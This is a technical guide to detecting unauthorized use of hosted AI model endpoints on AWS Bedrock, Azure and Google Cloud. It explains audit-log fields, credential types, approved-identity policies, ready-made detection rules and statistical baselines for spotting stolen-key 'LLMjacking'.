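# Detecting unauthorized access to hosted AI models

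## How a hosted model is called and what each call leaves in the logs

Many companies that use large AI models send requests to a hosted model endpoint instead of running the models themselves. The endpoint is a network address where a cloud provider or an AI company runs a model and answers requests that carry a valid credential. Unauthorized access can come from an account that nobody approved, an outsider with a stolen key, or an employee who uses legitimate access for a purpose the company never agreed to. Defenders have to rely mostly on logs to tell these calls from ordinary ones, because a log record is often all that remains of a call once the model has answered.

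Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use Amazon Bedrock to call models from Amazon, Anthropic and other companies. To make a call, a customer's program sends text to an address such as `bedrock-runtime.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, along with the name of a model and a credential. AWS uses the credential to identify the user, role or key that the log will show as the caller, then checks whether that identity's policies permit this call on this model. If they do, the model runs, and AWS bills the customer's account for each token (a word or part of a word) of input and output. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records who called which function, when and from where. If the policies forbid the call, the program gets an error and CloudTrail records the refusal.

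### Credentials

AWS manages permissions through identity and access management (IAM), which sorts most callers into users and roles. An IAM user is a long-term identity for one person or program. An IAM role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. Google Cloud also has service accounts, which are identities for programs rather than people. On AWS, programs usually use roles for this purpose.

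A user can hold a long-term key, which works until someone revokes it. A program that takes on a role receives temporary credentials, which expire within hours. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* recommends temporary credentials wherever they will work, because a leaked one is normally useless within a day, while a long-term key left in a forgotten file can still give access to the account a year later.

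Credentials also differ in how a program presents them. With ordinary AWS credentials, the program uses a secret to compute a signature for each request, by a hashing method that AWS calls SigV4, and AWS checks the signature. The program never sends the secret, and a copy of the signed request does not reveal it. With a bearer key, the program puts the key itself in a header of the request, and the key works for whoever presents it. *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, from the cloud security company Wiz, calls it surprising that AWS adopted this method. The connection is encrypted, so a stranger on the network cannot read the key in transit, but anyone who finds a full copy of the request, for instance in a debugging log, has the key.

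### Bedrock's own API keys

In 2025, AWS introduced bearer keys for Bedrock, called Amazon Bedrock API keys. AWS intends them for cases such as packaged software that can send a plain key but cannot sign requests. It now lists long-term and short-term keys for Claude Platform on AWS as well.

A short-term key lasts for 12 hours or until the session behind it ends, whichever comes first, and carries the permissions of the identity that made it. The user's machine makes the key with a small library that, as Wiz explains, signs a web address in advance and encodes the result as text. Because the machine does this without contacting AWS, CloudTrail has no event for the key's creation, and a defender first sees the key when someone uses it.

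A long-term key can last anywhere from one day to forever. AWS's sample event for creating one shows a lifetime of 36,500 days, about a century, although AWS's *API keys* recommends long-term keys "only for exploration". When someone creates a long-term key in the Bedrock console, AWS also creates an IAM user for it. The user's name begins with `BedrockAPIKey-`, and AWS attaches a policy called AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess. Despite the policy's name, Wiz found that it grants over half of all Bedrock permissions, including permission to create and delete guardrails, the filters on what a model may receive or return. According to *bedrock keys security*, the documentation of a tool for examining these keys, the policy permits 48 actions in Bedrock alone, and AWS never removes the users automatically, so they can accumulate in an account.

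When someone creates a long-term key, CloudTrail records a `CreateServiceSpecificCredential` event, and also a `CreateUser` event if the key was made in the console. An investigator who later finds a call by a user whose name starts with `BedrockAPIKey-` can check these events to see who requested the key.

When a call is made with a long-term or short-term key, AWS sets the field `callWithBearerToken` to true in the log but does not record the key itself. According to Wiz, the type of identity in the record shows which kind of key was used, since IAM users call with long-term keys and IAM roles with short-term ones.

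The field's location in the record depends on which Bedrock address received the call. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action*, a detection rule from a company that makes log-search software, checks for it under `additionalEventData`, which works for calls to `bedrock-runtime`. For `bedrock-mantle`, which takes calls from OpenAI's and Anthropic's software libraries, AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* lists the field under `requestParameters`. The service name in the record also differs between the two addresses. A search written for one address will therefore miss calls to the other without warning.

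### Three kinds of record

Control-plane audit events cover changes to the account and its settings, such as a new key, a deleted guardrail, or a change to logging. AWS calls these management events, and CloudTrail records them by default. The owner can search the last 90 days of events for free. To keep them longer, the owner sets up a trail, which copies events into Amazon's S3 storage.

Audit events for invocations record use of the models, where an invocation is one request that makes a model produce output. AWS generally treats high-volume activity of this sort as "data events", which CloudTrail logs only if the owner turns them on and pays for them. However, AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* lists the four common calls on `bedrock-runtime` (`InvokeModel`, `Converse` and the streaming version of each) as management events, so CloudTrail logs them by default at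 no charge. Calls to Bedrock agents and two-way streaming calls are data events, as is every invocation on `bedrock-mantle`, which is logged under the name `CreateInference`. AWS's statement that CloudTrail logs all API calls is therefore true of `bedrock-mantle` invocations only after someone has turned on data events.

Invocation logs, which are off by default, contain the prompts and responses themselves. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains how to turn them on, which the owner must do separately for each account and each region (a geographic area where AWS has data centers). The owner can send the logs to S3, to Amazon's CloudWatch log service, or to both, but bodies over 100 KB can be stored only in S3. These logs aren't available for `bedrock-mantle`, so a company that calls models there must use its own software to record the prompts if it wants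 them.

Price explains little of this. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events delivered to S3, so ten million `bedrock-mantle` invocations a month would add $10 to the bill, plus storage. The first copy of management events is free, but each further copy costs $2.00 per 100,000. A company that keeps one trail for the whole organization and another for the account would pay $200 for its second copy of ten million `bedrock-runtime` calls. Delivery straight to CloudWatch costs $0.25 per gigabyte, plus CloudWatch's own ingestion charge. The cost of invocation logs depends on how much text the models handle and how long the owner keeps it. An owner can also have data events analyzed without keeping them. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, a paid threat-detection service, collects Bedrock's data events through its own channel, even where the owner has no trail.

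A search of these records can overcount calls or miss them. A streaming call, in which the model returns its answer piece by piece, produces a second event when the answer is complete. This event records the number of tokens in and out, a useful clue to cost, and has the same event name, identity and address as the call itself. Only the field `eventType` distinguishes the two, and AWS warns that counting both overstates the volume of calls. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in the company's catalog of attack techniques, notes that model invocations count as read-only actions, so a search restricted to actions that change something misses them. However, the sample `InvokeModel` record in the Bedrock documentation has `readOnly: false`, so it is safer to search without that restriction.

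### One audit record, field by field

The record below follows the layout of AWS's samples but omits most fields, and the values are invented.

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-17T03:12:44Z",
  "eventSource": "bedrock.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "Converse",
  "awsRegion": "us-west-2",
  "sourceIPAddress": "198.51.100.23",
  "userAgent": "python-requests/2.32.4",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "IAMUser",
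    "arn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/BedrockAPIKey-7k2m"
  },
  "requestParameters": { "modelId": "anthropic.claude-opus-4-7" },
  "additionalEventData": { "callWithBearerToken": true },
  "errorCode": "AccessDenied"
}
```

**Identity.** The `userIdentity` block contains the account number and the user's name. The name and the bearer mark together show that the call used a long-term Bedrock key created in the console, but not who created the key or who holds it now. For a signed call, the block also contains an `accessKeyId`, the public half of the key pair, which a defender can use to identify which of a user's keys to revoke. AWS's sample entry for a call with an API key has no such field, and one user can have two API keys, so the log may not show which one was used.

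`sourceIPAddress` is the internet address from which the request reached AWS. A defender can compare it with the addresses of the company's offices and servers.

The **user agent** is the name and version of the calling software, here a common Python library for web requests. Elastic treats generic clients such as `python-requests` and `curl` as a further sign of a stolen key. This is a weak sign on its own, because AWS uses both in its instructions for calling Bedrock with an API key, and a customer who follows them will produce the same string. The client also sets this field and can write anything there.

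**Model and region.** `modelId` names the model, so it can reveal calls to a more expensive model than the company has ever used. `awsRegion` is the region that received and recorded the call. AWS can pass the request to another region with spare capacity to run the model. The log may then contain an `inferenceRegion` that differs from `awsRegion`, which is normal.

CloudTrail adds an **error code** only when a call fails. `AccessDenied` means that AWS recognized the credential but the policies did not allow the action. Misconfigured programs produce this error, and so do people testing what a key can do.

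The audit log doesn't include the prompt, so a defender who has only that log can see that someone called a model and when, but not what they asked for.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, automatically logs changes to resources, but it doesn't collect or store records of model calls until the owner creates a "diagnostic setting" that sends them somewhere, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. The relevant log category, RequestResponse, includes status codes and response times but not the text of the request or response. Microsoft's *Implement advanced monitoring for Azure OpenAI through a gateway* advises companies that need the text to put a gateway in front of the model, which is a program that receives requests and forwards them. The same page notes that Azure masks the last part of the caller's IP address. This leaves 256 possible addresses, while AWS logs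 the exact one. Since January 2024, the log has also included the caller's ID in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, according to Journey of the Geek (2023), a blog post with later updates. The ID helps only when the caller signs in through Entra, because Azure's API keys are static secrets for a whole resource and, as Microsoft acknowledges, can't identify a user.

Google Cloud's model service is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, Data Access logs contain the model calls and are off until the owner enables them, while Admin Activity logs cannot be turned off. A caller who signs in as a user or service account appears in the Data Access logs under that name, while every call with a standard API key appears under the one service account that Google has bound to the key, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data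 Access audit logs*. Calls with an "express mode" key leave no audit log that the customer can read. Google can also save a sample of full prompts and responses to a database table, but the table does not include the caller's identity or address.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to settings | Management events: on | Activity log: on | Admin Activity log: on |
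| Model calls | On for common `bedrock-runtime` calls; off for `bedrock-mantle` | RequestResponse log: off until routed | Data Access log: off |
| Prompts and responses | Invocation log: off; `bedrock-runtime` only | Not in the native log; needs a gateway | Sampled table, without the caller |
| Source address in the audit log | Full | Last part masked | Full |
| Identity behind an API key | IAM user or role | None | Bound service account; no log in express mode |

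A defender who moves from `bedrock-runtime` to `bedrock-mantle` or to either of the other clouds loses the free record of each call unless someone turns it on. If logging was off during an incident, the missing records cannot be created afterwards.

### The same record for owner and thief

AWS checks that a credential is valid and that its permissions cover the request, but it has no direct way to check that the person or program using the credential is the one the company gave it to. This limitation remains even with complete logs, and no setting removes it. Signatures don't help, because a thief who has copied the secret can compute a correct signature as easily as the owner.

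Using stolen credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense is most commonly called LLMjacking. In its catalog entry on the practice, AWS confirms that CloudTrail records the thief's calls under the same event names as legitimate calls, and that the account holder is responsible for the charges, even when the thief resells the access.

Without its last line, the sample record above would describe a successful call. That call could have come from the company's own nightly job or from a stranger who found the key in a public code repository, and the identity block would be identical in both cases. The two calls may differ in address, client software, model, region, hour, and the number of similar calls before and after. If the intruder calls from one of the company's own servers, using the company's own software, there may be hardly any of these differences.

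## Unapproved identities: what fixed rules can catch

A fixed rule compares a log record with a list or number chosen in advance. For example, a rule might trigger an alert if the caller is not on a given list, or on the fourth refusal within an hour. A defender can use fixed rules from the first day because, unlike a learned baseline, they need no history of what an identity normally does. But a defender can only use them to tell unauthorized calls from authorized ones if some field in the record differs between the two. Whether any field differs depends on what "unauthorized" means, and people use the word for four different situations.

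### Four meanings of "unauthorized"

Suppose an insurance company has approved two IAM roles for model calls. A program uses `claims-summary` to summarize claims, and staff use `analyst` to draft reports.

The simplest case is a refused call. For example, someone uses the company's `website-backup` role to call a model, and AWS refuses because the role's policies don't grant access to models.

AWS may also permit a call that nobody at the company approved. The role `report-builder` exists to move files, but the person who set it up gave it permission for everything in the account. When a developer uses it to call a model, the call succeeds.

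An outsider can also steal the credentials of an approved identity, such as `claims-summary`, and call models with them. Someone who acts under a legitimate identity in this way is called a masquerader.

An approved person can also use their access for an unapproved purpose. For example, an analyst who uses the company's model access to run a private consulting business is an insider with legitimate access.

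Fixed rules can detect refused calls and unapproved identities. The record of a refused call contains an error code, and a defender can check that `report-builder` is missing from the list of approved identities. When a masquerader or an insider makes the call, the identity in the record is on the list and AWS has permitted the call. The call is unauthorized because of who holds the credential or why that person is calling, and the audit log records neither.

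None of this covers shadow AI, which is employees' use of outside AI services that their employer has not approved. Those calls don't pass through the company's cloud account, so Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, try to detect them on employees' computers.

### Turning an approved list into a policy

An approved list states which identities may call models, which models each may call, and from which regions. The insurance company's list has two lines:

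| Identity | Models | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| `role/claims-summary` | Haiku 5.5 | `us-east-1` |
| `role/analyst` | Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | `us-east-1` |

On AWS, the company can enforce much of this list with a service control policy (SCP), which administrators attach to an account or a group of accounts. An SCP limits what users and roles in those accounts can do but grants no permissions itself. If the SCP forbids a call, the call fails even when the caller is an administrator of the account.

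AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* includes a sample SCP that denies `InvokeModel` and its streaming version on every model except those from Amazon and Anthropic. The owner can narrow the exception to one family or version by moving the asterisk in the model's name. The "deny all except" form keeps a new model blocked until someone approves it, whereas someone would have to extend a list of forbidden models whenever AWS added one.

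A company can apply the same form to identities:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "ArnNotLike": { "aws:PrincipalArn": [
      "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/claims-summary",
      "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/analyst"
  ] } }
}
```

`aws:PrincipalArn` is the full name of the calling user or role, so this statement denies model calls to everyone except the two approved roles. A similar statement with `aws:RequestedRegion` restricts the regions. The two tests need separate statements because AWS applies a statement only when all of its conditions hold. A combined statement would deny only the calls that came from an unlisted identity and also went to an unlisted region. The region list must include any region to which AWS may forward a request, or some legitimate calls will fail. `bedrock-mantle` logs its invocations as `CreateInference`,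 so a company that uses that address should check that its policy covers that action.

An SCP applies only to the users and roles of the accounts under it. It does not restrict the organization's management account, which is a reason to keep model work out of that account. AWS also warns that when callers from an outside account reach Bedrock through the company's private network connection (a VPC endpoint), only the endpoint's policy applies to them.

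Google advises companies to deny access to cloud model services by default and grant it only where someone needs it, according to Duggan's (2026) summary in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*. An account with no approved model use needs no exceptions, so its policy is very short.

### The same list as a query

An entry missing from an SCP stops a working program, whereas the same omission in a log search gives a defender an unnecessary alert. A company that isn't sure its list is complete can therefore run it as a log query for a few weeks and add the legitimate callers it finds before enforcing the policy. The query remains useful afterwards for accounts the SCP doesn't cover and for mistakes in the SCP.

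```
for each model call in the audit log
        (skip the completion events of streaming calls):

    who = the role behind the session, or the user

    if errorCode is AccessDenied or AccessDeniedException:
        alert "refused"
    else if who is not in approved:
        alert "unapproved identity"
    else if model is not in approved[who].models
         or region is not in approved[who].regions:
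        alert "unapproved model or region"
```

The line that sets `who` is easy to get wrong. When a program takes on a role, the `arn` field in CloudTrail contains both the role's name and a session name, which can change each time. A query that compares this field with the approved list will raise an alert on every legitimate call. The role's name appears without the session name under `sessionIssuer`.

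Here are five invented records from the insurance company, with the names shortened. The company's own addresses begin with 203.0.113.

| | Identity | Model | Region | Source address | Error | Query result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `claims-summary` | Haiku 5.5 | `us-east-1` | 203.0.113.10 | none | no alert |
| 2 | `report-builder` | Haiku 5.5 | `us-east-1` | 203.0.113.14 | none | unapproved identity |
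| 3 | `website-backup` | Opus 5.5 | `us-west-2` | 198.51.100.23 | `AccessDenied` | refused |
| 4 | `claims-summary` | Haiku 5.5 | `us-east-1` | 198.51.100.23 | none | no alert |
| 5 | `analyst` | Sonnet 5.5 | `us-east-1` | 203.0.113.31 | none | no alert |

Record 1 comes from the nightly claims job, record 2 from the developer who borrowed a file-moving role, and record 3 from an intruder testing a stolen credential. Record 4 comes from the same intruder, now using the credentials of `claims-summary`, which they found. Record 5 comes from the analyst, who is working for a private client. Four of the five calls are unauthorized in some sense, and the query finds two of them.

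If the intruder in record 4 had asked for Opus 5.5, the query would have raised an alert, because `claims-summary` may use only Haiku. Narrow lists catch only thieves who ask for something the real owner never uses. The source address in record 4 is also a clue, but testing addresses has its own difficulties.

Other fixed rules look for behavior typical of a thief. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises a high-severity alert when someone lists the available models and then calls one with an IAM user's long-term key. Elastic reasons that most legitimate Bedrock programs run under roles with short-lived credentials, so this sequence is unusual in production. The rule can catch a stolen key that belongs to an approved identity. It would miss record 4, where the credentials belong to a role, and any thief who already knows a model's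 name and skips the listing. It would also raise an alert for a new developer who lists the models and then calls one with a long-term key.

An approved list can also suppress alerts that a defender needs. *Detection Strategy for Cloud Service Hijacking via SaaS Abuse* (2025), from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs attackers' techniques, describes a rule that detects bursts of activity, such as large numbers of model queries. One setting limits alerts to roles and users outside a list of expected automation identities. This reduces unneeded alerts from busy programs, but a thief with the credentials of `claims-summary` could then make a million calls without triggering the rule. It is therefore safer to use the list to check who may call the model than to exempt the identities on it from other checks.

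### Refused calls

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* is a ready-made rule that detects repeated refused calls. Every ten minutes, version 4 of the rule searches the last hour of records for the error `AccessDeniedException`. It counts the refusals for each combination of user, model and account, and raises an alert when a count exceeds three. Elastic rates the alert high severity, with a risk score of 73 out of 100.

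The false positives that Elastic mentions come from users who misunderstand which models they may call and from policies that are too strict. A defender can usually resolve either case by asking the user one question, and the answer may reveal a mistake in the approved list.

The rule searches Bedrock's optional invocation logs, which many accounts don't have. A defender can run the same count on the refusals in CloudTrail instead. The rule also counts refusals separately for each model, so someone who tries ten models three times each produces 30 refusals and no alert. Counting how many different models AWS has refused to one identity would catch this. One would expect a person who doesn't know what a key can do to try many models.

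The right threshold depends on the identity. A data scientist who types a wrong model name four times is little cause for concern, but a single refusal for `website-backup` is worth checking, because that role has no need for a model. In the example above, Elastic's threshold would not have caught record 3.

A refused request can be the earliest warning of a stolen credential. A thief usually doesn't know what the credential permits, and the quickest way to find out is to try it. The refused attempt comes before any successful call or charge. Legitimate programs are less likely to be refused once they are running, because their developers have already tested them with the permissions they have.

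Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes a 2024 case that followed this order. An attacker controlled an IAM user with administrator permissions, but that user's calls to Bedrock models failed. The attacker then created new IAM users with access keys and a policy granting Bedrock permissions, and gave one of them a console login. From the console, the attacker submitted a `PutUseCaseForModelAccess` request, which Wiz thinks was a step toward accepting a model's license agreement. Someone responding to the failed calls could have disabled the first user before the attacker created the others.

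That warning may not appear today. An administrator has permission for everything, so the calls probably failed because nobody had yet enabled the models in that account. AWS has since started accepting the license agreements automatically, so an intruder with administrator permissions may succeed on the first attempt. An SCP restores the refusal, and without one, the accounts with the broadest permissions will produce the fewest refusals.

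### When someone switches on a model service

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) is a report by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response firm, Mandiant. In several of the incidents it covers, attackers activated and used model services that the victim had never turned on, according to Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. CyberInsider had already reported in 2024 that the security company Sysdig had seen attackers move from using active models to enabling inactive ones with stolen credentials.

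Google advises treating any unauthorized activation as a critical security incident. This may be the best fixed rule available for an organization that doesn't use models in a given cloud. Its approved list is empty, so it has no legitimate activations to sort through, and the alert can come before the first expensive call. Such an organization is also unlikely to be watching its model bill.

The events to watch differ between clouds:

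| Cloud | What someone has done | Event in the log |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Granted access to a model, submitted a use case, or accepted a license agreement | `PutFoundationModelEntitlement`, `PutUseCaseForModelAccess`, `CreateFoundationModelAgreement` |
| Azure | Created or changed an AI resource, or deployed a model in one | `Microsoft.CognitiveServices/accounts/write`, `Microsoft.CognitiveServices/accounts/deployments/write` |
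| Google Cloud | Enabled the model service in a project | `EnableService` or `BatchEnableServices`, for `aiplatform.googleapis.com` |

All three clouds log these changes by default. Unless the owner has turned on logging of model calls, an activation on Azure or Google Cloud may be the only trace of an intruder's model use apart from the bill.

Elastic has two rules for the AWS events. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Access Enabled or Entitlement Granted* covers successful activations, which Elastic rates medium, with a risk score of 47. *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* (2026) covers attempts that AWS refused, and raises an alert after a single refusal. Elastic calls such an attempt a strong sign that someone is testing the limits of a credential, but rates the alert low, with a risk score of 21.

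The score is probably low because innocent activity can also trigger the rule. Elastic lists new roles and users that don't have their permissions yet, deployment software that runs before its permissions are in place, and machine-learning teams trying out models in test accounts. It suggests exempting known workflows for particular users or roles. Elastic also labels the rule's noise level "unknown", so a company has to find out for itself how many false alarms to expect.

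Elastic writes rules for all its customers, including companies whose teams activate models every week, which helps explain why it rates the severity "medium" where Google rates it "critical". A company that knows which of its accounts have approved model use can set the severity by account, using critical where there is none and a routine check against the approved list elsewhere.

Automatic acceptance of agreements creates a gap here too. If a first call can make a model usable without a separate request, a rule that watches only the three AWS events may miss the activation. A second rule can cover this by alerting on the first successful invocation in any account that has had none in the previous 90 days, which is how long CloudTrail keeps records without charge. The owner can also limit who may subscribe to which models. AWS publishes two sample policies for this, based on the models'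 product numbers in its online marketplace. One allows only listed models, and the other denies unlisted models to privileged users who already have broad marketplace permissions.

### Four hard cases

The policy on `report-builder` contains the wildcard permission `"Action": "*"`, which allows every action on every service, including model calls. The word "Bedrock" doesn't appear in the policy, so a search of the company's policies for that word misses it. The query catches the role at its first model call, and an SCP would block that call. To find such roles before anyone uses them, a defender has to test what each role can do, for example with AWS's policy simulator.

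A wildcard permission can also start to allow more without anyone editing it. Kehao (2026), in *Day 35：Azure OpenAI 升級 Foundry*, tested this on Azure by upgrading an OpenAI resource to Microsoft's newer Foundry type, a change to one property. The upgrade increased the number of interfaces the resource offered from 12 to 65. A role with a wildcard permission, which could previously call only the OpenAI models, could now also call Microsoft's Language service. This was one developer's test on one resource, but it shows why an alert on permission changes isn't enough, since nobody had changed the role or its assignment.

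Many companies use deployment software that creates roles from templates and adds a random ending to each name, such as `claims-summary-x7kq2`. A list of exact approved names therefore raises an alert after every release. A list that accepts any name beginning with `claims-summary-` avoids this, but an intruder who can create roles can choose a name that fits. Sugue describes an attacker in Google's report who created and deleted short-lived service accounts to avoid controls.

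A better test checks who created the role. CloudTrail logs each `CreateRole` call with the identity that made it, so the query can accept a new role only if the deployment software created it. An SCP can stop everyone else from creating roles with that name prefix. Anyone who can change the deployment software's templates can then approve a role for themselves, so the company has to review template changes as carefully as it would review the list.

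**An emergency administrator role.** Companies often keep a role with full permissions for use when normal access fails, and exempt it from SCPs so that a faulty policy can't lock everyone out. This exemption makes misuse hard to prevent, but misuse is easy to detect because the role should be idle nearly all the time. The company can alert on every use and ask for the matching incident report. Few emergencies require calling a model, so a model call from this role should get an immediate response. The rule stops working if engineers start using the role for everyday tasks, because the alerts then become routine.

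**Another account can assume a trusted role.** The insurance company might let a contractor's AWS account assume `analyst`. During the session, the contractor acts as a role in the insurer's account, so the insurer's SCP applies and the log shows an approved identity calling an approved model. The query raises no alert, no matter who is using the contractor's account.

The insurer can trace the session back one step, to the account the caller came from. When someone takes on a role, CloudTrail records an `AssumeRole` event with that account's number and the public ID of the temporary credentials. The same ID appears in the records of later model calls, so a query can match those calls to the event and check the caller's account against a list of trusted accounts. This catches a role whose trust settings are too loose. For a cross-account request, though, the insurer's log may show only an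 internal code for the person, whose name is in the contractor's log.

Google Cloud similarly lets one identity create temporary credentials for another. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that attackers have used this feature to act as service accounts with higher privileges. If an attacker takes over the contractor's account, the insurer's query will raise no alert, because the account is trusted and the role and model are approved.

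## Baselines: how a detector learns what is normal for an identity

The insurance company's query raised no alert on record 4, the intruder's call with the credentials of `claims-summary`, although the call came from an address outside the company and the role's earlier calls had not. A defender could write rules about addresses, client software and so on for every role, but someone would have to maintain them all. A baseline is a statistical description of what an identity or account normally does. Software can compare each new call with it, which avoids much of the work of maintaining rules. A call that is improbable under the baseline is an anomaly, whether or not anyone meant harm.

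For most of these detectors, designers first choose which features of a call to use, such as the model or the source address. The software records those features over days or weeks to build a profile of each identity, and often of the whole account. It then scores each feature of a new call by how far it departs from the profile, and raises an alert when the combined score passes a threshold.

Amazon GuardDuty AI Protection does this for model calls on AWS. AWS's *ICYMI* (2026) dates the announcement to July 14, 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *AWS Security Hub expands coverage to Microsoft Azure* (2026) reported that the service became generally available that day. AWS describes the features and the alerts but has not published its scoring formula, so the examples below use standard formulas, which may differ from GuardDuty's, and invented numbers.

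### What GuardDuty profiles

AI Protection produces two kinds of alert, which AWS calls findings, from its baselines. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes them as follows:

| | AnomalousModelInvocation | CostHarvesting |
|---|---|---|
| Features | API, model, source address and its network owner, user agent | Average input tokens and average output tokens |
| Trigger | A significant departure from the baseline, such as an address, user agent or model not seen before | Token counts above the baseline, together with other unusual signals |
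| Default severity | Low | Low |

The API here is the function the caller used, such as `Converse` or `InvokeModel`. The network owner is the organization that runs the block of internet addresses the call came from, such as an internet provider or a cloud company. For both findings, GuardDuty keeps a baseline for each identity and another for the account. AWS's list of features doesn't include the hour of the call or the region, though AWS doesn't present the list as complete.

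The second condition for CostHarvesting helps prevent false alarms. Suppose `claims-summary` receives a claim with a 300-page medical file attached. The token count jumps, but the call comes from the usual server and the usual software, so the jump alone should not produce a finding. The condition also makes it easier for a thief who calls from that server with the same software to avoid a finding.

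AWS uses "cost harvesting" for two different attacks. In its documentation, the term means sending long or malformed prompts to run up the owner's bill. AWS's Michael Fuller, quoted in SiliconANGLE, uses it for LLMjacking. The two attacks can look different in the logs, because an attacker running up a bill has a reason to send enormous requests, while one reselling access may send thousands of ordinary size. AWS doesn't specify whether its average is per request or per period of time. If it is per request, the reseller's traffic could leave the average almost unchanged, and a defender would have to rely on the number of calls or on AnomalousModelInvocation.

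Staff may not see either new finding quickly. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes the older findings about unusual activity by users and roles, which cover management events and range in severity from Low for someone looking around to High for someone tampering with data. The two new findings carry the same "Impact" label as the tampering one but start at Low. A company that notifies staff only about findings rated Medium or above should make an exception for these two by name.

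The service also works region by region. *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた* (2026), a hands-on test by the Japanese cloud consulting company Classmethod, found that when AI Protection was switched on in Tokyo, the channel that collects events covered only that region. A thief can use any region that the account's policies allow, so a company needs either AI Protection in the regions it never uses or a policy that blocks model calls there.

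Classmethod also had GuardDuty generate a sample CostHarvesting finding. It listed the network owner, the API and the model as suspicious because GuardDuty had no record of them for the identity or the account. It listed nothing about tokens, and its severity was Medium instead of the documented Low. Samples contain placeholder data, so they show the layout of a finding more reliably than its logic.

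The layout has separate entries for unusual volume and unusual frequency. AWS's *ProfileSubtype* page lists the values such an entry can take: an average, a count, or one of the grades "frequent", "infrequent", "rare" and "unseen". For GuardDuty's older findings, AWS's *Finding details* defines frequent as daily to weekly, infrequent as a few times a month, and rare as less than once a month. If the new findings use the same grades, GuardDuty reports roughly how often it has seen a value as well as whether it has seen it before.

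### Scoring a category with surprisal

Features such as the model, the API and the network owner are categories. A detector can score them by surprisal, which measures how improbable a value is:

`surprisal = -log2(p)`

Here *p* is the probability of the value under the baseline, and the result is in bits. Each extra bit means the value is half as likely. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row has a surprisal of 10 bits.

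Suppose the insurance company's `analyst` role has made 10,000 calls, 9,000 to Haiku 5.5 and 1,000 to Sonnet 5.5, and someone now uses it to call Opus 5.5 for the first time. Based on these counts alone, the call would have a probability of zero and therefore an infinite score, which no finite history can justify. A common correction, add-one smoothing, adds one to the count of every category. The three categories here are Haiku, Sonnet, and any model not seen before.

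| Model called | Smoothed probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 9,001 / 10,003 | 0.15 bits |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1,001 / 10,003 | 3.3 bits |
| A model not seen before | 1 / 10,003 | 13.3 bits |

The score for an unseen value depends on the length of the history and hardly at all on how often that feature changes. This causes false alarms with the user agent, because each time a developer updates the library, the version number in the string changes and the next call scores 13.3 bits. Dropping the version number prevents these alarms but also hides a thief who uses another version of the same library. The designer faces the same choice with addresses. A laptop may get a new address every day from the same internet provider, so the network owner is a steadier feature than the exact address. GuardDuty profiles both the network owner and the address.

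### Scoring a quantity with the robust z-score

Token counts are quantities, and an exact count of 1,207 may never have occurred before without being odd. What matters is how far the count lies from the usual range. The robust z-score measures this:

`z = 0.6745 × (x - median) / MAD`

The median is the middle value of the past counts, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of their distances from it. In data that follow a bell curve, MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, so the constant puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score. A common cutoff is 3.5.

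If requests from `claims-summary` have a median of 1,200 tokens and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 150, a request of 9,000 tokens scores 0.6745 × (9,000 − 1,200) / 150, or about 35.

The ordinary z-score uses the mean and standard deviation instead, and one extreme value in the history can distort both. Suppose the role has made 99 requests of around 1,200 tokens and one of 100,000. The largest request barely changes the median and MAD, but it raises the mean to about 2,200 and the standard deviation to about 9,800, so the 9,000-token request scores only 0.7 and looks normal.

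The robust version fails when a scheduled job sends prompts of exactly the same length more than half the time, because MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. The usual fix is to set a minimum for MAD by judgment, perhaps 5% of the median.

### Combining the scores and choosing a threshold

When two features are independent, their probabilities multiply and their bits add. Suppose `claims-summary` has 10,000 past calls, all through the same API to Haiku, from the company's network and with the AWS library for Python. The table scores three new calls:

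| | Network owner | User agent | API and model | Total | Tokens (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nightly job (record 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.2 |
| The nightly job with a new client library | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 bits | 0.2 |
| The intruder (record 4), using `python-requests` | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 26.6 bits | 0.2 |

A threshold of 20 bits flags the intruder but not the library change. It would also flag an employee who works from home on a new laptop, since both the network and the software would be new. One event changed both features, so they aren't independent in that case, and adding their bits overstates how improbable the call is. A designer can reduce the double counting by using only the larger score from any pair of features that tends to change together, but this also lowers the intruder's total.

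The token score isn't in bits, so it can't simply go into the sum. A detector can instead use it as a second test that counts only when something else is also odd, as AWS does for CostHarvesting:

```
bits = surprisal of API + model + network owner + user agent
size = robust z-score of the token count

if bits > 20:
    alert "unusual invocation"
else if size > 3.5 and bits > 10:
    alert "unusual cost"
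```

Even with a score of 35, the 9,000-token request raises no alert here if it comes from the usual server and software, but it raises one if it comes from a new client library.

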